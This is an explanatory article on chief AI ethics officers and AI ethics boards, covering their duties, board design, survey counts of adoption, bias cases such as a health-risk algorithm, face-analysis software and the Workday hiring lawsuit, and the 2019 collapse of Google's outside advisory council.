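# Chief AI ethics officers and AI ethics boards: what they are expected to do and where they have failed

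## What AI ethics officers and boards are supposed to do

A chief AI ethics officer is a senior employee responsible for ensuring that a company's artificial intelligence (AI) meets the company's stated ethical principles. An AI ethics board is a group with much the same purpose, whose members may come from inside or outside the company. Companies have been creating both since the mid-2010s. A team building a product has a deadline and a sales target to meet, so it may miss a harm the product does, or notice the harm and have good reasons to keep quiet. Ethics officers and boards are meant to add a review by people who don't share those pressures.

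A few AI ethics officers and boards can stop a product when they find a problem. Most can only give advice, which the company can ignore.

### The officer

Minevich and Rossi (2021) published an early description of the job, *Why you should hire a chief AI ethics officer*, on the World Economic Forum's website. They wanted the officer to put a company's values about AI into practice across all its divisions, and thought the job required knowledge of AI technology, social science and business strategy. Rossi led AI ethics at IBM and Minevich advised Boston Consulting Group, and both firms sell AI services.

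The job title varies between companies. Accenture, a consultancy, has a "chief responsible AI officer", who signed the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in Computer Weekly's 2025 article *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers* that companies that work in many countries shy away from the word "ethics" because people disagree about what is right and fair, sometimes within one country.

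A chief AI officer's job differs from an ethics officer's in that it is to lead the company's adoption of AI, though it may also include responsibility for the risks. According to GZERO Media's *Everyone has a chief AI officer now*, some chief AI officers see themselves as evangelists for the technology, while others work closely with ethics, risk and legal staff. Lan Guan, Accenture's chief AI officer, told the NZ Herald that the job involved ethics and regulatory compliance as well as computer science and business. This overlap is awkward because an executive judged by how much AI the company uses has a reason to approve a doubtful product.

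Compliance officers check that a company obeys the law and its own rules. Drug makers and financial firms have had compliance boards for decades, according to The Org, a website about how companies organise themselves. But a lawful product can still harm people, and an ethics officer is supposed to consider that too. Gopinath Polavarapu, an executive at the software company Jaggaer, told Computer Weekly that other executives look after uptime, security and the lawful use of data, while the ethics lead asks whether a decision is fair, whether anyone can explain it and whether it makes inequality worse. Many companies blur the distinction between compliance and ethics by putting the data protection officer, who oversees compliance with privacy law, in charge of AI. Purcell doubts this is enough. Companies now buy models trained on vast amounts of outside data, and a privacy specialist may not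 know what to ask the supplier about that data or how the model was tested.

The responsible AI team tests products for harms and helps product teams apply the principles. In a large company, the team does most of the daily work and the officer is accountable for it. A small company may have no team, and sometimes no officer. Isabella Grandi of the technology company NTT Data told Computer Weekly that most organizations add ethical oversight to someone's existing job, often in legal or data governance, where it has little influence.

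The officer's first task is to turn principles into procedures. "Our AI will be fair" tells an engineer nothing. "No system that affects a customer's money goes live until the team has reported its error rates for each group of customers" tells the engineer what to do on Tuesday. The officer also advises product teams while they design, trains staff to recognise problems early, keeps up with new regulations and explains the company's systems to regulators. Few people in the post do only one of these things. Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, surveyed 351 organisations and found that 64% of the most senior AI governance roles had a mixed mandate, which might combine strategy, ethics, audit, risk, compliance and training. (The next section takes up the argument that no one person can hold all the expertise this calls for.)

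Frank Buytendijk, a digital ethicist at the research firm Gartner, warned in Computer Weekly that appointing an ethics officer may lead everyone else to conclude that ethics is now that officer's job and not theirs.

### One product through a review

Suppose a home insurer wants a system that reads incoming claims and flags those likely to be fraudulent. The insurer and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow Purcell's account of the job in Computer Weekly. In that account, the ethics lead joins a project at the start, sets requirements, brings in people the system will affect, and has a say in the final decision on release.

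The review begins while the project is still a two-page proposal. The officer asks what happens to a flagged claim and learns that payment stops for three weeks while an investigator looks into it. A practitioner whom The Org interviewed suggests asking at this stage what the world would look like if every company deployed the product, and which groups it could harm by accident. Both questions lead the officer to consider the honest customer with a burst pipe and no savings. The officer asks the team to talk to claims handlers and a debt charity before choosing its data. This delays the project by a month, but the delay does little harm because nobody has written any code or promised a launch date.

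Ten weeks later the team tries a prototype on 20,000 old claims whose outcomes the company already knows. The system wrongly flags 3% of honest claims overall, but 9% of those from people writing in a second language, because it has learned to treat unusual phrasing as a sign of fraud. The officer asks for a change, and the team removes phrasing from the inputs. The system then wrongly flags 4% of honest second-language claims, but it catches only 60% of frauds, down from 66%, and the head of claims points out what that will cost. There is no rule for how much fraud the company should accept to spare honest customers a three-week wait, so somebody has to decide.

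The final step before launch is the meeting that decides on release. If the company's rules require the officer's formal approval, the officer can block the product unless the chief executive overrules the refusal. If the officer only advises, the head of claims can have the objection minuted and launch the more profitable version anyway. Until this meeting, the two arrangements may have looked identical. After launch, when the monthly error figures arrive, an adviser can only write a memo about them, while an officer with authority over live systems can have the product switched off.

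Frimpong and Botchey asked senior managers how much authority the most senior AI governance role in their organisation had, whatever its title, and got 285 usable answers. The role could approve or veto AI systems in 58 organisations, was advisory but influential in 113, and was confined to documentation and compliance in 56. Another 39 respondents called it symbolic, and 19 did not know. Because the managers were describing their own employers, the "symbolic" answers are harder to discount than the "veto" answers.

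An officer's rank and reporting line (the person or body they answer to) matter for the same reason. Polavarapu wants the ethics lead to report to the chief executive, the risk committee or the board of directors. Purcell would accept a vice-president in the department of the chief data officer or chief information officer. This puts the officer closer to the work, but they may then have to object to a product their own boss is responsible for. In Frimpong and Botchey's survey, only 22 of 284 organisations placed their top AI governance role among the most senior executives, and 79 of 282 respondents were not sure who the role reported to.

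### The board and its five design questions

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". The paper is mainly about the companies that build the most advanced AI, and it judges each design more by whether it would reduce harm to large groups of people than by whether it would protect the company from lawsuits and bad publicity. Its conclusions rest on reasoning and a handful of examples. Nobody has been able to compare enough boards to measure which designs work.

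Schuett and colleagues begin with the board's responsibilities, which its charter should set out along with its powers, membership and procedures. A board might advise the company's directors on research priorities, partnerships or new investors. This helps only if the directors understand risk and are willing to act on it, since the ethics board usually cannot make them. Reviewing releases lets the board help prevent harm more directly, because the decision to release a model is often the last good chance to find a flaw and hold the model back. A board could also support risk assessments, for instance by pointing out dangers missing from a list or by hiring outsiders to attack the system. Schuett and colleagues warn, however, that other teams may check less carefully if they think the board is checking too. A board could review the company's risk management as a whole, which adds little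 if an internal audit department already does so but possibly a lot if there is none. It can also interpret the company's principles, deciding for example whether releasing an easily misused model would break a promise to be "socially beneficial". Finally, it can receive reports from whistle-blowers, as discussed below.

An AI ethics board can be a separate organisation that has a contract with the company or a group of the company's own employees. An outside board can bind the company through the contract, and its members do not depend on the company for a career, but it learns less, and more slowly, about what goes on inside. Members of an internal board hear what is happening and know whom to ask, but management can dissolve the board whenever it likes, and they have less protection if they argue for something unpopular.

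Membership covers how people join and leave, how many there are, what they know, how much time they give and whether the company pays them. The first appointments matter most, and Schuett and colleagues suggest leaving them to a formation committee with the time and knowledge to choose well. After that, the board is more independent if it picks its own new members, and if the company cannot remove anyone over the substance of a decision. Most boards have between 10 and 20 members. Larger boards can take on more cases and include a wider range of views, while smaller ones agree more easily but are more affected by one member's conflict of interest. Most boards would benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise, and from members of groups that AI systems have tended to harm. Companies can easily underestimate how much time members need, because someone who gives an hour or two a week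 cannot seriously review a complicated system before its release.

Seemingly minor rules about how decisions are made can keep a board from doing its job. If the charter requires too large a majority or too high a quorum, the board will tend to do nothing. If only the company can call an extra meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency that the company would prefer not to discuss.

The larger issue is whether the company has to obey the board. A company may reject an advisory board's recommendations, but it has committed itself, by contract or charter, to carry out a binding decision. Even a board with binding powers cannot physically stop a release, and a company that breaks its contract faces, at worst, legal liability for the breach. The contract may also let the directors override the board under certain conditions. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board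 with binding powers, the Oversight Board that rules on posts on Meta's social networks. An advisory board can still put pressure on a company by publishing its advice, and its members can resign in public. Employees or shareholders may also take up the cause.

Finally, a board needs money and information. A company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect route, such as a trust that the company funds several years ahead. Information is harder to arrange because the company may withhold facts, send them late or bury them in long documents, even unintentionally. A board should therefore check what management tells it against other sources, including internal auditors and employees it trusts. It may also want money for outside experts, since no board will know everything it needs to.

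Almost every choice that would make a board stronger also gives a company a reason to refuse it. Schuett and colleagues therefore expect few companies to accept an outside board with binding powers. They claim only that a board is an extra layer of defence, which mostly supports or duplicates what other parts of the company do and is worth having when the stakes are high.

Buytendijk thinks power can even be a drawback. In Computer Weekly he recommends that the ethics officer chair an advisory board to which managers freely bring their dilemmas, and argues that they will stop coming if the board can take control of their projects. He adds that Gartner asked advisory boards how often companies fail to follow their recommendations, and that this "essentially never happens". However, the boards were reporting on themselves, and a board that recommends only what management already wants would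 also report that its advice is followed. Polavarapu, by contrast, favours committees that test every release.

### Ethics washing and whistle-blowing

That last possibility is close to ethics washing, which means using ethical language or ethical bodies to improve a company's image without changing what the company does. Schuett and colleagues apply the term to companies that keep ethics principles mainly for public relations. The accusation is easy to make but hard to prove, because outsiders can't tell from a company's public statements whether a board that never objects in public is settling problems privately or has no influence. A product that the company delayed, changed or dropped because of the board would be better evidence of its influence, but companies seldom publish such decisions.

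Sometimes the evidence comes from a whistle-blower, someone inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger internally, to an authority or in public. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model. The head of research wants to release the model anyway and threatens to dismiss the engineer for speaking up. Dismissing the engineer would be retaliation, which also includes demotion and withheld pay. The engineer could go to an ethics board, which could take the case to the directors' risk committee, or advise the engineer on getting a lawyer, or even on going to a government agency or the press. Because the board works for the company or under contract to it, the engineer could also tell it secrets that would be dangerous to make public.

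The arrangement depends on staff trusting the board to protect them. At least one member should have experience with such cases, and a mishandled case could leave the engineer worse off than staying silent. Few companies have shown that they offer anything like this. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers the public documents of 2,972 companies, only 2.3% of which gave evidence of an internal channel for employees' complaints about AI. Of the companies that did, most pointed to several channels at once or to their general whistle-blowing system, and about 3% named a technology committee.

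### How far the roles have spread

A company named Lucid appointed what may have been the first chief AI ethics officer in 2014. The person who held the post made that claim ten years later in The Innovator's *The Case For Appointing A Chief AI Ethics Officer*, and regretted that "far too few organizations" had followed. Interest grew towards the end of the decade. By 2019 Google and Axon, which makes equipment for the police, had both announced outside boards, and Accenture had published a white paper on how to build ethics committees. Minevich and Rossi wrote in 2021 that the officer's role was on the rise at leading companies. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute predicted that organisations with such an executive would lead the field, but added that ethics could not replace human rights.

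The chief AI officer role spread faster than the ethics role. The number of companies with a head of AI roughly tripled in five years, according to LinkedIn figures that both The Innovator and GZERO Media cite, and the US government told its agencies to appoint chief AI officers too. In 2025, Computer Weekly reported that the ethics role "hasn't taken off" outside large technology vendors, and one interviewee, the founder of a software company, called a dedicated AI ethics officer a unicorn. Most of the article's interviewees work for vendors and consultancies, and some of their claims are salesmanship, such as that ethics audits are associated with doubled returns on investment. But people who sell AI governance have no obvious motive to understate the demand for it.

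Nobody keeps a register of these officers and boards, so the available counts differ in whom they cover and what they look for.

| Count | Who was covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| World Benchmarking Alliance, 2024 | 200 large technology companies | 41 with a structure such as an ethical AI committee, up from 19 in 2023 |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026 | 2,972 companies, chosen largely by size | 3.8% with an AI ethics committee; 0.8% with an outside AI ethics advisory board |
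| Frimpong and Botchey, 2026 | 351 organisations that answered a survey | About 7% with an AI ethics officer, 11% with a chief AI officer, 26% with an AI governance committee, 28% with a responsible AI lead |

The technology companies' figures come from the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). In a newer count by the Alliance, which scores large companies on their conduct, 24 of the 200 companies explained their internal AI governance and 77 had public AI principles. Explaining how governance works is a stricter test than having a committee, so the drop from 41 to 24 does not necessarily mean that committees disappeared. When it published the 2024 figures, the Alliance cautioned that forming a committee does not guarantee responsible choices.

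The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted only what companies had explicitly stated in public, and some companies may have committees they don't advertise. The 0.8% of the sample that reported having an outside ethics board amounts to about 24 companies. The same report found that 40% of companies had a board or committee overseeing AI. This usually means that some or all of the directors have AI on their agenda, which is much weaker oversight than an ethics board. Among companies worth $50 billion or more, 16.4% reported independent AI ethics resources of some kind, compared with 6% of the smallest companies.

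Frimpong and Botchey's numbers, by contrast, probably overstate how common AI ethics officers are. They looked for organisations that already used AI or showed an interest in governing it, including some that were hiring for governance jobs, and then asked respondents to pass the survey on. Even in that sample, only about 23 of the 351 had one. In the Asia-Pacific region 6 of 49 organisations had an ethics officer. In North America only 2 of 76 did, but 31 had a responsible AI lead. The numbers are small, but they fit Purcell's remark about companies avoiding the word "ethics" and suggest that some of the work goes on under other titles.

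Much larger figures circulate, but they use looser measures. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) put the share of organisations "working on AI governance" at 77%, though a single meeting might count as working on it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also trains people in AI governance, and its survey partner, Credo AI, sells governance software. BSI, a British standards body that certifies companies' AI management, found that only 24% of organisations had an AI governance programme. A salesperson could cite the 77% to persuade a hesitant company that everyone else has started, or the 24% to warn that most companies are dangerously behind. Neither figure measures how many companies employ someone who can reject a product.

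## Bias scandals and the argument for mixed expertise

Companies filling ethics roles and boards are commonly advised to choose people from a mix of professions and to include people whom the product will affect. Much of the case for that advice comes from products that turned out to be biased, or were accused of it, after they had already been used on thousands or millions of people.

### The health-risk algorithm

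Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use software to score patients and pick out those who seem to need it most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

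The study compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. It drew on each patient's score, the data used to calculate it and medical records of what happened next. The hospital automatically put anyone above the 97th percentile forward for enrolment. It referred anyone above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

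Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score was not measuring medical need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

Although the software did not use race, it was biased because its maker had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Costs are easy to find in insurance claims, and sicker people usually cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that even insured patients may have no transport to a clinic or be unable to leave a job or a child to go there, and that some Black patients distrust doctors or get worse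 treatment from them. The software gave people who had gone without care the same low scores as people who had not needed it.

Statisticians can test for this kind of bias by checking calibration. A score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white], which means that Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome. The software's score is nearly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the score is not calibrated for illness, so a company that tested only for cost would have found almost no bias.

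Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software put forward automatically. To estimate the share without the bias, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the next two patients were equally sick. The Black share rose to 46.5%. This figure is more a benchmark than a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real tool would have to predict. The researchers also trained new versions of the software, again without using race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the software predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up.

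The researchers had no contact with the maker until they had finished. The maker then repeated the analysis on its own data for almost 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the maker tried replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

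### Who could have caught it before release

A statistician who checked only how accurately the software predicted cost would have approved it, as would much of the profession. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used tools of this kind, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. To find the fault, the statistician would have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, which depends on facts about healthcare. Once someone had asked that question, statisticians still had plenty to contribute. For example, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the problem to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients a tool selects.

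Doctors were already part of this process and corrected very little, even though clinicians know that a patient with small bills isn't necessarily well. Of the patients the programme enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. A doctor sees one patient and one score at a time, and would need thousands of both to notice that the scores were too low for one group. A clinician on the design team would have had a better chance of catching the problem, because the team would have been considering whether spending is a good measure of sickness in general.

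The best candidate is probably someone who studies unequal access to healthcare. Researchers had known for at least two decades that Black Americans receive less care than white Americans with the same needs. Anyone who knew this and knew that the software predicted cost could have foreseen the bias without looking at any data.

Patients could have explained why someone with diabetes misses check-ups, but they could not have found the fault alone, because they could not see each other's scores and many did not know they had been scored.

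*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* similarly divides the blame among several professions. Data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would distort a cost-based measure, ethics and compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and clinicians may not have known what a low score could hide. These are guesses, because Obermeyer and colleagues studied the software and did not observe the meetings that produced it. Their own team is some evidence for mixing professions, though, since its four members worked in emergency medicine and public health, general medicine, health policy and a business school.

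### Face analysis and hiring software

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested all three systems on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type. Official portraits should be easy to classify, and overall the systems were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time, but the errors were very unevenly spread.

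| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the difference, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent. All three systems again did worst on darker-skinned women. A company that relied on existing collections of test photographs could easily have missed this, because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in the two collections the study examined were lighter-skinned. The study did not test face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person.

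The dispute over hiring software is still in court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and was rejected every time, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the case proceed on the theory of "disparate impact", under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The court also accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, who had plausibly given it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

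In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge let the claims under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, and in September the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked her to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

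Workday denies that it does. It told Fortune (2025) that its customers make the hiring decisions and that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the job's and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. The health-risk software didn't use race either, so this does not rule out bias. Mobley's CV, for instance, lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could indicate his race. Workday makes a stronger argument in its November filings. It says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Bot Mutiny also reports Workday's point that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from the case contain no ages. An internal reviewer with only those data could not have tested for age bias either.

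Workday has a chief responsible AI officer and, by mid-2025, had two outside accreditations for its AI work. These did not prevent the lawsuit, but being sued does not prove that the officer failed. Outsiders cannot know what the officer found and fixed before release.

### The argument, premise by premise

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, draw a lesson from the health-risk case. They want specialists in statistics and machine learning to work closely with people from law, the social sciences and the humanities, and to develop algorithms together with those whom the algorithms are likely to affect. They also propose a rotating panel of stakeholders from several disciplines to investigate the effects of automated decisions. The general argument for such "multi-stakeholder expertise" goes roughly like this:

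1. The harms that AI does cross the boundaries between professions.
2. No one person knows enough about all of those professions.
3. The people whom a system affects know things that the experts don't.
4. So a review needs a mixed group, with several professions and some affected people in it.

The health-risk software is a strong example of the claim that harms cross professions, because it predicted cost well and only knowledge of healthcare exposed the problem. The face-analysis software is a weaker example, because fairly ordinary testing, with help from one dermatologist, was enough once somebody thought to report the error rates for darker-skinned women separately. For faults like that, a company needs a thorough tester more than a panel.

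No one person knows enough, but a well-read officer could telephone a health economist without convening a group. The officer must first realise, however, that there is something to ask. An officer who assumed that cost was a sensible yardstick, as in the actuaries' comparison, would have had no reason to call. Other professions are therefore most useful early on, while the team is still choosing what the system will predict.

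Affected people know things that experts don't. Mobley could see a hundred rejections, while each employer saw only its own. But his experience can't show whether the software caused them, which is the question Workday's comparison of employers addresses. Experience like his gives a reviewer something to test. Some of what people hope to learn from affected groups could also come from specialists. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* calls for knowledge of community engagement and health inequalities, which a public-health expert might have without being a patient.

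Affected people should also be included because they live with the results, whether or not they know more than anyone else. In the experiments by Obermeyer and colleagues, the patients the software selected by predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of all spending and 10.5% of active chronic conditions. Selecting by predicted illness changed those figures to 12.1% and 14.8%. An insurer trying to control spending might prefer selection by cost, while a patient with three chronic illnesses would probably prefer selection by illness, and no expert can settle that disagreement by calculation.

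### Objections and replies

The people who found or alleged these faults didn't sit on any company's board. Obermeyer and colleagues worked independently of the software's maker, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products that anyone could try, and Mobley was a job applicant. (Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the companies tested, but the test needed no inside access.) This may be a reason for companies to give researchers their data instead of setting up panels. However, outsiders usually arrive late. The health-risk software was already in use across the country, and its critics could explain the bias only because they had an unusually complete set of data, which most companies keep to themselves. We also can't tell from these cases how often internal review works, because companies seldom publish what their own reviewers catch. A company could also do both, and have its board decide which outsiders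 get access.

Expertise may also change nothing if the experts cannot see the product or influence the decision. A health economist who receives only a slide saying "accurate and race-blind" cannot assess the software. Mixed expertise is therefore at most one of several things a review needs. A review does not always need power over the company, however. The maker of the health-risk software worked on a correction after Obermeyer and colleagues, who had no authority over it, showed it their results. Axon decided against face recognition on its police body cameras in 2019 after advice from an ethics board that could not compel it. Obermeyer and colleagues warn, though, that their experience may not be typical of other developers.

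A representative may not speak for the whole group. In the face-analysis results, Face++'s software made errors on 0.7% of darker-skinned men's faces, 6.0% of lighter-skinned women's and more than a third of darker-skinned women's. If the company had invited one darker-skinned man to speak for darker-skinned people and one lighter-skinned woman to speak for women, both might have been fairly satisfied with the software. Choosing representatives can also cause conflict, as it did with Google's outside council in 2019. Rotating the members, as Kusner and Loftus suggest, brings in more experiences over time. It is also safer to check what a representative reports against data from the whole group than to treat it as the group's verdict.

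Finally, large groups make it unclear who is responsible. If fifteen people approve a product, each can assume that somebody else checked the difficult part. Responsibility can also become unclear between companies. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute, and an employer could answer that it relied on the software. The usual remedy is to have advisers put their objections in writing and one named person make the decision and sign it. This makes it clear whom to blame, but it also lets that person overrule advisers who know more.

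## Google's outside advisory council, 2019

In March 2019 Google created the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to advise it on AI. It appointed eight outsiders from very different backgrounds, roughly the mix that supporters of mixed expertise recommend. Google dissolved the council nine days later, before it had met, after staff protested against one of its members.

### Project Maven and the AI principles

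Google wanted outside advice partly because its employees had revolted over its Pentagon contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage as part of the military's search for targets. Thousands signed a petition in 2018 and several resigned, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Google's managers defended the contract at first, but in June 2018 they announced that they would not renew it when it expired in 2019, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026).

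Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It set up an internal review to decide what these promises meant for particular products. A "responsible innovation" team, which included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, assessed each project first, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Within about six months Google had completed more than 100 reviews, VentureBeat reported, and Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, wanted to add an outside advisory group.

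### What Google planned

Walker (2019) introduced the group on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Five members were academics: Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; De Kai, a researcher in language technology; Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist; and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher. The other three were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran the drone company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

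The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising its discussions. Walker gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples of topics it would consider. He also said at a conference in San Francisco that he wanted to see what agenda the members would set, according to The Japan Times (2019). Google did not offer to pay the members. In *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022) complain that it wasn't clear which projects the council would monitor, whom it would report to or which executives would act on its advice.

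Google had been more specific in private. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) revealed that the members were going to spend their whole first meeting looking for weaknesses in Google's draft face recognition policy. Google told her it had looked for people who knew things its own staff didn't, differed widely from one another, and would speak bluntly but also listen and change their minds. Bryson insists that the council was not an ethics board and that nobody meant it to control Google. But Walker had presented it as help with problems arising under the AI Principles, which he called an "ethical charter", so it is easy to see why almost everyone else called it an ethics board.

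### Nine days

Acquisti withdrew on 30 March. He wrote on Twitter that he didn't believe the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, and declined to explain further. Schuett and colleagues interpret his withdrawal as a protest against how Google had set up the council. He may also have objected to another member, but he did not say so.

On 1 April a group of employees published a letter calling on Google to remove James. Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President … Off A.I. Council* that they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and cited her tweets, including some opposing the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. By that evening, 855 employees and 143 people from outside the company had signed. The number of employees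 passed 1,600 the next day. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) attributes the letter to 2,476 employees, and later counts are slightly higher.

Gibbens's appointment was also controversial because her company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. It reopened the argument about Maven, though the petition was about James. Some employees defended James's appointment as a way to hear more views, or at least as clever politics, according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*.

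The remaining members now had to justify staying. Floridi called the invitation to James "a grave error" and recommended that Google remove her, but he stayed on the council to argue against her views. Bryson also stayed, and defended herself by saying that she knew "worse about one of the other people".

Google closed the council on 4 April. The company said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", and that it was "going back to the drawing board" and would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

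### Why it failed

James's appointment started the revolt, and Google had prepared badly for it. Floridi did not know in advance who the other members would be, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Bryson remembers an email that "finally revealed" the names, which she was too busy to look up. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, said Google had made a huge mistake by not telling members about each other. She was one of fourteen people who commented in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, none of whom defended the choice of James. The philosopher Patrick Lin complained that Google had invited "some important people we know" and only one trained ethicist, and compared this to a council on AI law with a single lawyer.

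But a bad appointment doesn't explain why Google closed the whole council. The petitioners wanted James removed, and Google could have done that and kept the other six members, or explained publicly why it wanted her. Bryson had expected Google to do one or the other, and wrote afterwards that the people who had called her naive were right.

Google blamed the "environment", and it was under political pressure from both sides. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump around the time of the announcement, and Trump tweeted that they had discussed "political fairness". MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) suggested that Google might have picked James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right. If so, removing James would have made those critics angrier than if Google had never invited her. Keeping her would have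 prolonged the revolt at a company where 20,000 employees had walked out a few months earlier over its handling of sexual harassment. Closing the council avoided both problems, though not completely, since James later asked how Google could expect conservatives to defend it now.

A politically mixed panel might still have lasted. One of the letter's drafters told MIT Technology Review that James was more than just a conservative voice, and objected to her particular positions on transgender people, immigration and climate change. A less well-known conservative might have drawn less opposition. But an opinion piece published by Fox News placed James's views "squarely within the mainstream" of public debate. If that is right, staff who would not accept James would probably not accept many other prominent conservatives either. Google closed the council without trying a replacement, so it remains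 unclear whether staff would have accepted one.

Some critics thought the council would have failed whoever sat on it. The day before it closed, a Vox journalist argued that it was badly designed. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) repeated the point, calling a seat on the council "an unpaid, toothless position" and arguing that members could not have learned what Google was doing with AI in four meetings, let alone given detailed advice on it. Several of MIT Technology Review's experts agreed that the design was flawed. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of a product. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a board with authority to reject projects, and Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted real oversight powers and public criteria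 for choosing members.

These are good reasons to think the council would have achieved little, but they don't explain its collapse well. A powerless board can survive for years because nobody has much reason to attack it, and giving this one a veto would have made James's appointment more alarming to the people who signed the letter. A light schedule doesn't make a board useless, either. Axon's ethics board officially met only twice a year, with informal contact in between, and still influenced the company's decision on face recognition. Axon did pay its members, at $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended.

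The plan's vagueness probably did more damage than its weakness. Google had published the members' names and biographies but not its reasons for choosing them, so people had to judge what the company wanted mainly from the list of names. Raicu thought the discussion might have gone differently if Google had given more context. If staff had known that eight people with clashing views would spend a day criticizing a draft policy, they might still have objected to James, but they would have had less reason to see her appointment as an endorsement.

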